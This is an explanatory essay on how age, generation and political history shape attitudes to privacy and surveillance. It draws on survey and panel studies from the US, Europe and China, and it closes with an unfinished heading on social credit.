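A 2012 Pew survey asked whether targeted ads are a fair trade for a free service. Slightly less than half of young adults agreed, even though the question did not describe the tracking. KALW's *When It Comes To Online Privacy, A Disconnect For The Young* describes a Pew study in which 9% of teens were "very" concerned about advertisers and other third parties getting their information, compared with nearly half of their parents.

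### What students showed strangers on Facebook

*Silent Listeners* (Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti, 2012) measured behavior instead of relying on survey answers. It followed 5,076 members of Carnegie Mellon University's Facebook network from 2005 to 2011, recording each year what their profiles displayed to an account that belonged to the network but had no friends on it. Most of the members were undergraduates when the study began, born between about 1982 and 1988, so many were aged 18 to 24 in 2009. The table shows some of the results.

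| Visible to strangers in the network (%) | 2005 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 86 | 22 | 15 | 13 |
| Political views | 60 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Phone number | 34 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| High school | 86 | 22 | 39 | 41 |
| Hometown | 79 | 14 | 33 | 41 |
| Favorite music | 67 | 14 | 37 | 36 |

Until October 2009, the users showed strangers less and less of every kind of profile information. Then public sharing of high school, hometown and favorite music rebounded, while sharing of birth date and political views kept falling. Stutzman and colleagues trace the rebound to two changes Facebook made between their 2009 and 2010 visits. On December 9, 2009, Facebook introduced a new privacy interface, which many users found confusing. In April 2010 it began turning profile entries such as hometowns, schools and favorite bands into links to public pages, and these were the entries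 that rebounded. The screen that asked users to approve the links had buttons for "Link All" and "Ask Me Later" but none for refusing, and the option to choose pages one by one was in smaller type.

Zuckerberg spoke a month after his company changed its privacy settings, and after these users had been hiding more from strangers for at least four years. The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that Facebook had not adequately told users that its new interface overrode their earlier choices. The company settled in 2011.

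Zuckerberg was partly right, though. Stutzman and colleagues argue that the same users were probably revealing more to their Facebook friends. The number of profile fields more than tripled between 2005 and 2012, and Facebook said in 2011 that the average user was sharing twice as much every year. Whatever users showed their friends also reached Facebook, and often the makers of apps. One analysis of 9,000 popular apps concluded that users had shared their basic information with apps more than 500 million times. These figures come from outside the Carnegie Mellon data, so the evidence for the increase in sharing is less direct. The findings suggest that people did share more information, but less openly with strangers.

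Because this panel follows a single cohort, it can't separate the effects of aging from those of changing times. These students graduated and looked for jobs while Facebook was opening to parents and employers, and either could have made them more cautious. They were also early users at one selective university, but Stutzman and colleagues note that surveys and a study of New York users found the same move away from public sharing.

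### Three million chances to refuse

Goldfarb and Tucker (2012), in *Shifts in Privacy Concerns*, compared a simpler behavior across ages, which was declining to state one's income. From 2001 to 2008 a market research company ran online product surveys that ended by asking respondents their income, with an option to decline. The wording stayed the same throughout, and the company collected more than three million responses. On average about 13% declined, while fewer than 0.5% skipped any other question.

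Refusals rose by 1.3 percentage points a year, after allowing for county, type of product and other factors. Older people refused more, with a difference of 4.6 points between a 25-year-old and a 45-year-old. The gap between young and old also widened. According to the regression that allows for this:

yearly rise in refusals (percentage points) = 0.17 + 0.026 × age

This gives a rise of about 0.8 points a year among 25-year-olds and 1.9 among 65-year-olds, so the gap between them grew by about a point a year.

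The 25-year-olds of 2008 were less willing to state their income than the 25-year-olds of 2001, by almost six points, which is the opposite of what we would expect if each generation cared less about privacy than the last. But older people's refusals rose faster, so young people looked increasingly careless by comparison. Anyone who watched only that gap would have thought Iger was right, and *Technology, Age, and Shifting Privacy Concerns* (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2011), the longer version of the study, remarks that the results fit his quip.

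Goldfarb and Tucker suggest that people had come to see more situations as private. At first, respondents were more willing to state their income after questions about products like detergent than after questions about loans or medicines. That difference shrank every year and had disappeared after about eight years. This change accounts for 24% of the rise in refusals, and it was sharpest among older people. The people who spent the most time online were the least likely to refuse, so growing familiarity with the internet doesn't explain the trend.

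Three-quarters of the rise remains unexplained. The respondents were different people each year, so some of that may reflect changes in who was online or who answered pop-up surveys. The main analysis leaves out anyone under 25, because a student who declines to state an income may not have one. The gap still widened with all ages included.

### The privacy paradox

Researchers call the mismatch between people's stated concern about privacy and their readiness to give away personal information the "privacy paradox". Young adults in 2009 seemed to be a clear example, since 88% wanted a law requiring websites to delete their data while many of them kept giving websites more. One interpretation is that actions show what people really want better than survey answers do, because respondents give up nothing by supporting a new law.

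Critics of that reading object that the actions often weren't free or informed choices. People who wrongly think the law protects them underestimate the risk they are taking. Default settings matter too, as the rebound on Facebook showed. In a legal study, *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014) notes that many people click "I agree" to any statement they see on the web, which makes consent poor evidence of approval. Others disclose out of resignation.

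Another objection is that people mean different things by "private". Someone who hides a birth date from strangers but shows it to 300 friends is being consistent if those friends are the intended audience. Facebook can see the date too, but users can easily forget this. Stutzman and colleagues cite experiments in which people who felt more in control of their information revealed more sensitive things to strangers. Detailed privacy settings may have had the same effect by drawing users' attention to other users and away from the company.

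The critics have the stronger argument, at least about young people. When the choice was simple and visible, as with a "prefer not to say" option or a setting that hides a profile from strangers, young people's behavior moved in the same direction as their stated concern. The two diverged mainly when the data went to a company in the background. Disclosure is therefore a poor measure of tolerance. It still matters for control over surveillance, because sales depend on what people do, while laws depend more on what they say they want. As a result, a company can collect a lot of data from a generation that would vote to restrict the collection.

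### The same people at 35 to 41

Joseph Turow, a researcher on the 2009 survey, guessed in 2013 that young people might become more like their parents as they matured. The survey's 18- to 24-year-olds are now about 35 to 41. Nobody has followed them individually or asked their age group all the 2009 questions again, but other surveys give some idea of their later views on privacy.

In 2013, members of the first social media generation were 22 to 28 and differed from their elders mainly over government surveillance. In a Pew Research Center poll that June, 45% of people under 30 put privacy ahead of investigating terrorism, compared with 35% of those aged 30 to 49 and 27% of those 50 and over. Two years later, Pew found that 24% of adults under 50 approved of the government's collection of phone and internet data, compared with 42% of older adults. Much of that gap reflected uncertainty, since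 32% of the younger group and 19% of the older group had no opinion. At most 44% of the younger group and 39% of the older group disapproved.

In the same 2015 report, 93% of adults said it was important to control who could get information about them, and the answers did not differ significantly by age, so there was little room for convergence. Age groups differed more on manners, with 52% of people over 50 saying it was very important that acquaintances not ask them highly personal questions, compared with 37% of younger adults.

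By 2019 the group was 28 to 34 years old. A survey of more than 8,000 American consumers, with a particular focus on millennials, found concern about online privacy across generations (infoDOCKET, 2019). However, Pew Research Center's *Americans and Privacy* (2019) reports that older Americans were less likely to think they benefited from companies' use of data. A six-country study, Technology Policy Institute's *Privacy Preferences Differ by Gender and Age, But Not by Income*, gives some reason to doubt that income matters much, so this gap may not close as younger people acquire more money to protect.

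Pew Research Center repeated several of its questions in May 2023, when the group was 32 to 38. The share of adults concerned about how companies used their data was nearly 80% in 2019 (Abril, 2019) and 81% in 2023 (9to5Mac, 2023). The share who understood little or nothing about what companies did with their data rose from 59% to 67%. The share concerned about the government's use of data rose from 64% to 71%, and Pew found that Republicans in particular had grown more worried. Cohort replacement is too slow to explain that increase.

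These national averages show that the country's concern had not faded as the supposedly indifferent generation reached its thirties, but they do not track that generation separately. If its members had stayed indifferent, other people's concern would have had to grow to make up for it.

Recent surveys about newer technology also show little difference by age. About 55% of people in every age group YouGov surveyed worry that companies will learn about people's lifestyles from wearable devices. In February 2026, 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and younger adults were also deeply skeptical of AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

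In June 2026 Pew Research Center found that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, the first time a majority of them had said so. That put them level with people 65 and over and with people in their 30s and 40s, a group that now includes everyone who was 18 to 24 when Iger spoke. This is only indirect evidence about monitoring, because concern about AI also covers jobs and many other issues besides privacy.

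## Government cameras in the home: young Americans in 2023 and 2026

The first social media generation turned out to care about being monitored, but the Cato Institute (2023), a libertarian research organization in Washington, reported that many in the next generation would accept government cameras inside their homes. It found that 29% of Americans under 30 were in favor, compared with 20% of those aged 30 to 44 and 6% of those over 45.

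Respondents said whether they would favor or oppose government cameras inside every home as a way to curb domestic violence and other crimes. Overall, 14% were in favor and 75% were opposed, most of them strongly.

The question came from a survey about central bank digital currency, electronic money that a central bank would issue. The Cato Institute says it surveyed 2,000 Americans, but Kanapi (2023) reports in *Overwhelming Majority of Americans Oppose US CBDC* that Cato surveyed 2,126 adults with the polling firm YouGov between February 27 and March 8, 2023. YouGov draws its samples from an opt-in panel, so the respondents were probably volunteers.

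Cato said it did not know how much of the gap was due to generation and how much to age, but suspected that part of it was generational. Everyone in the over-45 group was at least 11 when the Berlin Wall fell, and Cato suggested that news about Soviet surveillance had taught them to distrust governments that watch their citizens.

If Cold War memories made the difference, support should be sharply lower among people born before the late 1970s than among those born after. Support fell by nine points between the two younger groups, whose typical ages are about 13 years apart, and by 14 points between the two older groups, whose typical ages are more than 20 years apart. That is about 0.7 and 0.6 points per year of age, so the figures fit a steady decline with age as well as they fit a sharp break. Cato also worried about what would happen "if these trends continue", but one survey can't show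 a trend.

### How careless answers inflate a rare opinion

Opt-in panels reward people for each survey they finish. Some of these people, whom pollsters call bogus respondents, rush through without reading the questions or lie about themselves to qualify for more surveys.

In February 2022, Pew asked people in an opt-in sample whether they were licensed to operate a class of nuclear submarine. Among respondents who said they were under 30, 12% said yes, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic. The true share rounds to zero. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) suggests that bogus respondents may claim to belong to these groups to get past screening questions. Many of the 12% may therefore be 30 or older.

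A few such people can greatly inflate support for an unpopular idea:

measured support = (1 − c) × true support + c × y

Here c is the share of respondents who are careless and y is the share of them who choose the answer in favor. Suppose that only 5% of people of any age really want cameras in every home, and that every careless respondent ticks "favor". If 1% of older respondents are careless, their measured support is 0.99 × 5 + 1, or about 6%. If 12% of young respondents are careless, theirs is 0.88 × 5 + 12, or about 16%. The poll would show a gap of about ten points between the generations even though their real support is the same.

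The error is largest for rare opinions because careless respondents add to the few people who sincerely hold them. If true support were 50%, the same 12 careless people would raise the measured figure only to 56%.

Careless answering at the rate measured with the submarine question therefore could not produce Cato's 29% by itself. If true support were 5%, reaching 29% would require about a quarter of the young respondents to answer carelessly and every one of those careless respondents to choose "favor".

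A later poll by the same firm gives some idea of how large the problem could be. In December 2023, The Economist and YouGov found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, word for word, only 3% of adults under 30 agreed. In the opt-in poll, 48% of young adults opposed legal access to abortion, compared with 23% in Pew's sample. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) concluded that the Holocaust finding was almost certainly wrong.

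Careless answers could raise agreement from 3% to 20% if about 17.5% of the young respondents were careless and all of those careless respondents agreed with the statement. If the Cato poll had the same share of careless young respondents and they all chose "favor", true support for home cameras among the young was about 14%. That is still more than twice the figure for people over 45, but the gap shrinks from 23 points to about eight. The estimate is rough because the two polls were nine months apart and careless people may not answer both questions the same way.

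### Signs of carelessness in the Cato data

Other results from the Cato survey fit the idea that some respondents said yes to everything. According to the Cato Institute's *Only 16% of Americans Support the Government Issuing a Central Bank Digital Currency* (2023), 53% of people who favored a central bank digital currency also favored home cameras, compared with 2% of those who opposed the currency. Among people who claimed to be very or extremely familiar with this obscure subject, 58% supported the currency, compared with 16% of the public as a whole. People under 30 made up 42% of those who said they had heard a lot about the currency.

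Cato interprets the link between support for the currency and support for the cameras as a greater willingness to give up some privacy for order and security. That may be true of some respondents, but people who approved of everything to finish the survey quickly would produce the same pattern.

Differences between other groups are only partly consistent with bogus responses. Support for cameras was 25% among Hispanic respondents and 9% among white respondents, as we would expect if bogus respondents were claiming to be Hispanic. But support was highest among Black respondents, at 33%, and nearly equal among men (15%) and women (13%), although bogus respondents tend to claim to be men. Carelessness probably explains a large part of the result, but not all of it.

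*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer 2026) shows that the problem persisted in late 2024, when Pew tested 11,114 opt-in respondents. The questionnaire included four trap questions, and 18% of respondents gave a false answer to at least one. For example, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used a social network that Pew had made up. Before any screening, 10% of respondents aged 18 to 29 answered "yes" to at least ten of 15 unrelated questions, compared with 7% of all adults.

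Removing everyone who failed a trap question almost eliminated this habit of saying yes, but it only partly fixed the tendency of careless people to choose whichever answer comes first. Averaged over 13 questions, putting an answer first instead of last raised its share among young respondents by 11 points before screening and four points afterward. Among people 65 and over, the effect was three points even without screening.

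Mercer also tested a method some pollsters use, which is to ask respondents for their names and addresses and keep only those they can find in a file of registered voters. About half of the sample refused. Only 3% of those who refused said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. A pollster who used this method would therefore discard many of the most reliable respondents, and probably many of those who care most about privacy.

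### What young and old accepted in 2026

In June 2026, YouGov asked 1,003 adult citizens many questions about government surveillance. The table shows selected answers from *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026). The questions about groups of people concerned monitoring those groups' online activity.

| Answer (%) | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable to monitor suspected domestic extremists | 49 | 61 | 78 | 81 |
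| Acceptable to monitor people who attend protests | 24 | 30 | 37 | 44 |
| Acceptable to monitor U.S. citizens | 21 | 29 | 23 | 22 |
| Never acceptable to use facial recognition on a citizen in public | 30 | 27 | 27 | 20 |
| Never acceptable to monitor data from smart-home devices | 30 | 30 | 33 | 34 |
| Never acceptable to monitor financial transactions | 20 | 22 | 29 | 29 |
| Never acceptable to monitor medical records | 33 | 40 | 51 | 53 |
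| Would give up more privacy for less crime and terrorism | 32 | 30 | 33 | 41 |

The youngest group had 271 members and the oldest 193, so a difference between them of less than about ten points could be due to chance. The gaps on suspected extremists, protesters and medical records are much larger than that, while those on facial recognition and giving up privacy are about that size. Answers to a related question support the gap on facial recognition, though, as half of those aged 18 to 29 would ban police from using the technology, compared with 31% of those 65 and over.

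Young people were generally less willing than old people to accept government monitoring of particular groups. Only 27% of them accepted monitoring of international students, compared with 58% of the oldest group. Gun owners were one of the exceptions, as 45% of the young and 38% of the old accepted monitoring of them.

General views on mass surveillance differed little by age. About 58% of the youngest group and 61% of the oldest considered collecting Americans' phone and internet data an unnecessary intrusion. About 28% of each group said monitoring private social media messages was never acceptable.

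Young people objected less than older people to monitoring of medical records and financial transactions, possibly because older people tend to have longer medical histories and more money to protect. If so, today's young adults will become more protective of these records as they age. Among young people, 31% were "very concerned" about their personal information online, compared with 45% of the oldest group.

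Cato had suggested that young people were more willing to give up privacy for safety, but when YouGov asked about that trade, the young were no more willing than the old. YouGov also asked about government monitoring of data from smart-home devices, which can include indoor cameras. Only 4% of people under 30 said this was always acceptable, and another 46% would allow it only when the person was under investigation for a crime. Cameras in every household would record people who are not suspected of anything, so the 4% is the better comparison with Cato's 29%. The comparison is loose, because YouGov's question did not mention domestic violence and came three years later, but a difference this large adds to the doubts about Cato's figure.

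### Uncertainty and carelessness in the YouGov survey

Young people were much more likely to say they were not sure. On medical records, 20% of those aged 18 to 29 gave that answer, compared with 8% of those 65 and over. On tracking a person's location by GPS, the figures were 22% and 5%.

Unsure answers affect comparisons between age groups because they count as neither accepting nor objecting. Among people with an opinion, 41% of the youngest group and 58% of the oldest said monitoring medical records was never acceptable, a gap of 17 points instead of 20. Leaving out the unsure widens the gap on facial recognition in public from 10 points to about 15 and narrows the gap on suspected extremists from 32 points to 23. The direction of the gap stays the same in all three cases.

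YouGov's 2026 respondents also came from its opt-in panel, so some of the young ones may have been bogus. Any who carelessly said yes would make the young look more accepting of monitoring, as such respondents probably did in the Cato poll. But in 2026 the young were usually less accepting than older respondents, so removing them would widen the gap.

Respondents who clicked at random are a separate risk, because they would pull every figure toward the middle. When asked about monitoring suspected extremists, respondents could choose "acceptable", "unacceptable" or "not sure". If young people actually accepted this monitoring at the same 81% rate as older people, two-thirds of the young respondents would have to have clicked at random to lower their figure to 49%. That is implausible, especially since only 4% chose "always acceptable", the first answer listed, for smart-home data. Random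 clicking could more easily have distorted gaps of around ten points. Some careless respondents may also have chosen "not sure", which would exaggerate how undecided young people are.

### How much of the gap is party?

Republicans were far more accepting of government monitoring than Democrats in 2026, and older Americans were more favorable to the Republican president, Donald Trump. The age gap could therefore reflect party rather than age itself. YouGov published its results by age and by party but not by age within each party, so the overlap between the two gaps has to be estimated.

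Monitoring suspected domestic extremists was acceptable to 89% of Republicans, 61% of Democrats and 57% of independents. If people in the same party answered alike whatever their age, the 32-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups would require everyone under 30 to be an independent and everyone 65 and over to be a Republican.

A more realistic estimate starts from approval of Trump's handling of surveillance, which was 24% in the youngest group and 39% in the oldest. Judging by how each party answered that question, the Republican share would have to be about 25 points larger in the oldest group to produce this difference. Party would then account for about eight points of the 32-point age gap on suspected extremists and about ten points of the 20-point gap on protesters. Party makes the age gap on medical records harder to explain, because Republicans objected less than Democrats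 to that monitoring. An older and more Republican group should therefore have objected less than the young, but it objected much more.

The answers also depended on which agency was involved. YouGov asked how often technology companies should hand over their customers' data on request. For requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which carries out deportations, 42% of the youngest group and 20% of the oldest answered "never". The figures were 17% and 13% for the FBI, and 16% and 19% for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Much of young people's wariness in 2026 was thus about immigration enforcement rather than government access to data in general.

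Party explained even less of the Cato result. In 2023, when the Democrat Joe Biden was president, 17% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans favored home cameras. Even if all the young respondents had been Democrats and all the old ones Republicans, party alone would have produced a gap of six points, not 23.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

YouGov had asked many of the same questions a year earlier, between May 30 and June 3, 2025. Acceptance of monitoring fell for 11 of the 12 groups of potential targets that appear in both surveys, and rose by one point for the other group, children. The table compares some results with those of YouGov's *Privacy and Govt. Surveillance* (2025).

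| Acceptable to monitor (%) | 18–29 in 2025 | 18–29 in 2026 | 65 and over in 2025 | 65 and over in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected terrorists | 76 | 58 | 92 | 84 |
| International students | 41 | 27 | 62 | 58 |
| Journalists | 35 | 25 | 36 | 39 |
| U.S. citizens | 29 | 21 | 26 | 22 |

Across the 12 groups, acceptance fell by an average of ten points among people under 30 and six among those 65 and over. The drop was too fast for cohort replacement to explain, so it was a period effect. The longer list of groups in 2026 may have contributed, because additions such as Muslims and pregnant women could have made respondents think more about abuses.

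Acceptance also fell much more among Democrats, by 11 points on average, than among Republicans, by three. Over the same year, disapproval of Trump's handling of surveillance rose from 39% to 55% among people under 30 and from 43% to 50% among those 65 and over. These patterns suggest that distrust of the administration lowered acceptance, although two surveys of different people can't prove it.

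The share of people willing to give up privacy for less crime and terrorism also fell, from 42% to 34%, with declines in every age group and party. This erased the increase since 2017 that YouGov had reported a year earlier. But the share who said monitoring was never acceptable changed by no more than two points for each of the eight kinds of information in both surveys, from e-mails to smart-home data.

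Trust in the government's information also shifted with the change of president. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while among Democrats it fell from 72% to 41%. If acceptance of monitoring depends on this trust, some of the party gap would reverse under a Democratic president, as the 2013 polls on the NSA suggest.

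Young adults were also warier than older adults in 2013, so distrust of Trump can't be the only reason for the age gap in 2026. It better explains why the gap widened after 2025, and that increase may fade after Trump leaves office.

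## Growing up under state surveillance in Europe and China

The Cato Institute suggested that news about Soviet surveillance might explain why older Americans rejected home cameras. If so, living under such surveillance ought to have a stronger effect, though people who grew up with it may also have got used to it, or learned at home and at school not to object. Estonia was under Soviet rule until 1991 and Portugal was a right-wing dictatorship until 1974, so researchers can ask people who came of age under those regimes what they think of monitoring in a democracy.

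### Two generations in three countries

Kalmus, Figueiras and Bolin (2025), in *The Surveillance Survival Paradox*, compared people born between 1946 and 1953 with people born between 1988 and 1995. In autumn 2020 they surveyed 3,221 internet users in Estonia, Portugal and Sweden, more than 1,000 in each country. The next year they interviewed 71 people from the same two generations, some alone and some in small groups.

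The researchers consider the ages from 17 to 25 formative. The older generation was that age in the 1960s and 1970s, when a student in Estonia could lose a university place for dissident views and the authorities refused many people permission to travel abroad. Portugal's political police relied on a network of civilian informers. The younger generation reached the same ages after both countries had become democracies. Sweden, a democracy throughout, served as the comparison.

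The survey first asked what people knew about state surveillance in their own country. These figures combine people who knew someone affected with people who had only heard such stories:

| Knows or has heard of (%) | Estonia, older | Estonia, younger | Portugal, older | Portugal, younger | Sweden, older | Sweden, younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who practiced politics or religion in secret | 56 | 44 | 51 | 35 | 21 | 41 |
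| Someone whom the authorities kept from travel, study or a job because of their past or politics | 60 | 36 | 45 | 24 | 18 | 37 |
| Jokes or rumors about state surveillance | 60 | 65 | 72 | 58 | 35 | 65 |

It then measured tolerance with two sets of statements, which Bolin lists in full in *An Authoritarian Personality for the 21st Century*. Five statements covered the state. Respondents rated, from 1 to 4, whether they minded the authorities having access to their social media data, and whether the authorities had every right to monitor online communication to prevent terrorist attacks, riots or foreign interference. The fifth was about tracking people with drones, apps and location data to stop the spread of disease. Seven other statements covered companies, and most were about whether people were happy for a company to use their information under some condition, such as getting a discount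 or being able to opt out.

In all three countries, older people were more tolerant of online state surveillance, and younger people were more tolerant of companies collecting and using their data. American polls about the NSA and targeted ads have shown the same split.

The Swedish sample makes it possible to estimate what the dictatorships contributed:

effect of growing up under Soviet rule = (older − younger in Estonia) − (older − younger in Sweden)

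The gap between generations in tolerance of monitoring can be compared in Estonia and Sweden. Sweden had no dictatorship, so its gap comes from other influences, such as aging or having grown up with the internet. If those influences work the same way in Estonia, subtracting the Swedish gap from the Estonian one leaves the effect of Soviet rule. Kalmus and colleagues describe the gaps as surprisingly similar across the countries, so the effect seems to be small. It may not be zero, because *Who is afraid of dataveillance?* (Kalmus, Bolin and Figueiras, 2024), an earlier article on the same survey, concluded that a country's history shapes the gaps.

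Differences between countries mattered about as much as differences between generations. Bolin notes that older Portuguese were less tolerant of state surveillance than young Estonians, and about as tolerant as young Swedes. Part of the reason may be that Estonia's present government has invested heavily in public trust, for example with an online tracker that lets citizens see which organizations have used their data.

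Among individual respondents to the survey, those who reported more experience of state surveillance, whether in life or through books and films, were neither more nor less tolerant of monitoring by the state or by companies. Older people, people who trusted institutions, and people with obedient, less individualistic attitudes were more tolerant of monitoring by the state. Young people and people who used the internet confidently and in varied ways were more tolerant of monitoring by companies. People who tolerated one kind of monitoring also tended to tolerate the other, even though age was related to the two in opposite ways.

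Bolin adds that people who wanted a strong government, and who preferred "law and order" to civil rights, were more tolerant of state surveillance but not of corporate surveillance. These political views were less common among Estonians of both generations than among young Swedes and young Portuguese, so Soviet rule doesn't seem to have left Estonians with a preference for authority.

### Why Sweden shows the same pattern

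In interviews, several older Estonians who had suffered most under Soviet rule were the most relaxed about monitoring today. One man, whom the authorities had barred from leaving the Soviet Union for seven years, thought it pointless to complain about data collection. A woman said she felt calm partly because "I also remember how people were surveilled back then." Kalmus and colleagues call this the "surveillance survival paradox", in which people who got through a dangerous regime feel they can easily cope with a mild one. This possible explanation fits Estonia and Portugal better than Sweden.

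Older Portuguese people were similarly calm, but for a different reason. To them, "surveillance" meant the political police, and some didn't use the word for anything else. One woman said of companies tracking people online, "I don't think it is surveillance."

The survey shows that experience of a police state did not make people more fearful of monitoring, but it doesn't show that the experience made them more tolerant. The evidence for that part of the paradox is a few interviews. If only people whom the police had personally harmed became more tolerant, the survey could have missed it, because some of its questions grouped them with people who had only heard stories.

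To explain the Swedish results, Kalmus and colleagues propose that older Swedes knew how harsh the neighboring Soviet Union was, while young Swedes had nothing to compare their government with. Their data make this doubtful, since only 42% of older Swedes had seen or read anything about state surveillance, compared with 61% of young ones, and the older Swedes they interviewed showed little interest in the subject.

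The researchers also point out that Swedish state surveillance has grown. A 2008 law expanded the interception of phone and internet traffic crossing Swedish territory, after a fierce debate that young people may have followed more closely because they spend more time online. This could explain why young Swedes reported more experience of surveillance than older Swedes. It explains their lower tolerance less well, because individuals' experience of surveillance didn't predict their tolerance of it.

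The simplest explanation is that something common to all three countries produced the pattern. Older people in each country said they were ordinary pensioners who had nothing to hide and would be safer with more cameras. Younger people in each country depended on online services and had accepted the loss of privacy that came with them. "There's nothing I can do," said a young Swede who worked on her phone. Her remark expresses resignation rather than tolerance, and some of the young people's apparent acceptance of surveillance by companies is probably resignation too.

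A shared cause could still be either an age effect or a cohort effect. The survey's timing may also have widened the gap. It took place during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when people around 70 were at much greater risk than people around 30, and one of the five statements about the state concerned disease. Everyone in the sample also used the internet, which was less common in the older generation.

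### Stasi informers and trust

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 142,000 unofficial informers in the 1980s, or a little under 1% of the population. They kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on colleagues, neighbors and friends. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) uses the uneven spread of informers across counties, from 0.12% to 1.03% of residents, to estimate the long-term effects of surveillance on people.

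The Stasi might have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the government or where the economy was stronger, so comparing heavily watched counties with lightly watched ones would be misleading. The economists therefore compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of a district border. East Germany's central government made nearly all policy and the districts carried it out, but each district's Stasi office chose its own strategy for spying. Neighboring counties under different Stasi offices would be similar in most ways but have different numbers of informers.

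Some counties might still have had peculiarities that attracted informers, so the economists predicted each county's share of informers from the average in the rest of its district and used only the predicted part of the difference between neighbors. They then matched people whom a long-running panel study had interviewed since June 1990 to the counties where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell, even if they had since moved.

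For each additional 0.14 percentage points of informers in the population, which is one standard deviation, the estimates were:

| Outcome after reunification | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | −0.10 standard deviations |
| Interest in politics | −0.26 standard deviations |
| Intention to vote | −4.5 percentage points |
| Monthly income of people in work | about −€84 |

The trust questions date from 2003 and 2008, so the effect had lasted well over a decade. In the raw data, people from heavily watched counties were slightly more trusting, and the relationship turned negative only when the economists compared neighboring counties. As a check, they made the same comparison using figures from the 1920s and 1930s, such as voter turnout and unemployment, and found no differences that matched later Stasi presence. One weakness is that district borders created only modest variation.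 The share of informers differed by an average of 0.149 points between neighboring counties across a border, compared with 0.121 points between neighbors in the same district.

The study did not ask people whether they accepted surveillance, so it is only indirect evidence about tolerance. Lower trust might make people less tolerant, since Kalmus and colleagues found that people who trusted state institutions were more accepting of state monitoring. However, the economists compared East Germans who were watched more with those who were watched less, so their results can't show how people would have felt if nobody had watched them. The effect on politics matters more for public control of surveillance, because people from heavily watched counties were less interested in politics and less likely to vote. Even if they disliked being watched, they would have been less likely to do anything about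 it.

In 2013, after reports that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, German officials attributed the public's anger to memories of the Stasi, according to The Japan Times' *Stasi legacy gives Germans different view on NSA spying* (2013). Some of the Stasi's victims were skeptical of this explanation.

The clearest lasting difference in Germany concerns free speech. The Leibniz Association's *Echoes of communism* (2024) describes a study by the economists Milena Nikolova and Olga Popova, who used interviews with the same people in 1996, 2006 and 2016. In 1996, 6.3% of former East Germans chose protecting free speech as the most important of several political goals, compared with 21% of West Germans. The gap was 14.7 percentage points in 1996 and 15.4 in 2016. It was wider among people who had lived longer under the East German state.

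Both groups had aged 20 years and lived through the same events in a reunified country, so neither aging nor those events can easily explain a gap that hardly moved. This is good evidence that upbringing can permanently affect a norm close to privacy. But the list also included maintaining order and fighting rising prices, and someone who had lived through East Germany's economic collapse could put prices first and still think free speech important. Among people born after 1989, however, easterners valued free speech as much as westerners. Lichter and colleagues similarly found smaller effects among their respondents' children, who were 15 or younger when the Wall fell. If effects like these fade within a generation, cohort replacement will eventually remove them from the national average.

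### Facial recognition in China and the West

China differs from these cases because monitoring is still expanding and the people surveyed live under the government they are asked about. *Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021) surveyed 6,633 internet users in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in August and September 2019. Such comparisons are unusual, as about a tenth of the 251 studies of attitudes to AI reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) covered more than one country.

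The table combines the survey's result on facial recognition, partly from Freie Universität Berlin's *The End of Anonymity?*, with two figures that Kostka and colleagues give as background:

| Country | Accept facial recognition | Government should "definitely" have the right to film people in public | Surveillance cameras per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 67% | 43% | 14.4 |
| United Kingdom | between China and Germany | 35% | 7.5 |
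| United States | 47% | 23% | 15.3 |
| Germany | 38% | 26% | 6.3 |

Exposure to cameras alone does not explain these differences. The United States had slightly more cameras per person than China, yet Americans were the least likely to say that their government should definitely have the right to use them. People in the four countries more readily associated facial recognition with convenience and security than with surveillance or control.

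Chinese respondents' acceptance was also conditional. In a separate study of 6,100 Chinese citizens that Kostka and colleagues cite, 83% wanted more control over their data and 75% wanted the option of traditional identification. Other studies found that Chinese citizens trust the central government more than private companies to run surveillance technology.

### AI traffic cameras

*AI Eyes on the Road* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, compares ratings of traffic surveillance with and without AI. It analyzed 601 online responses, about 200 each from China, Europe and the United States. Each person rated three systems. In the conventional one, human operators watch the footage. In the AI version, software spots accidents and violations, identifies the vehicles and pedestrians involved, and reports to security officers. The third system adds facial recognition and shows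 violators' faces, names and IDs on roadside screens, as some Chinese cities have done with jaywalkers.

Respondents rated statements such as "More systems like this should be used" from 1 to 7. The average acceptance scores, adjusted for age and gender, were:

| System | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cameras | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| AI cameras | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
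| AI cameras with public shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

People in Europe, the United States and China were about equally willing to accept conventional cameras. Adding AI lowered acceptance by about a point in Europe and the United States but made no real difference in China. Age had no statistically significant effect on acceptance, so the results don't support the idea that younger people are more tolerant of AI monitoring. Some volunteers were recruited by participants who knew them (snowball sampling), so the averages may not represent the three populations.

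Wang and colleagues suggest that familiarity could explain both results. Conventional cameras have been widespread everywhere for decades, while AI is more common in daily life in China, from payments to policing. If they are right, Western objections to AI cameras should weaken as the cameras spread. But the experiment did not measure familiarity. The Chinese scores also barely vary across three very different systems, so they could reflect people giving a safe answer whatever the question.

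### Social credit

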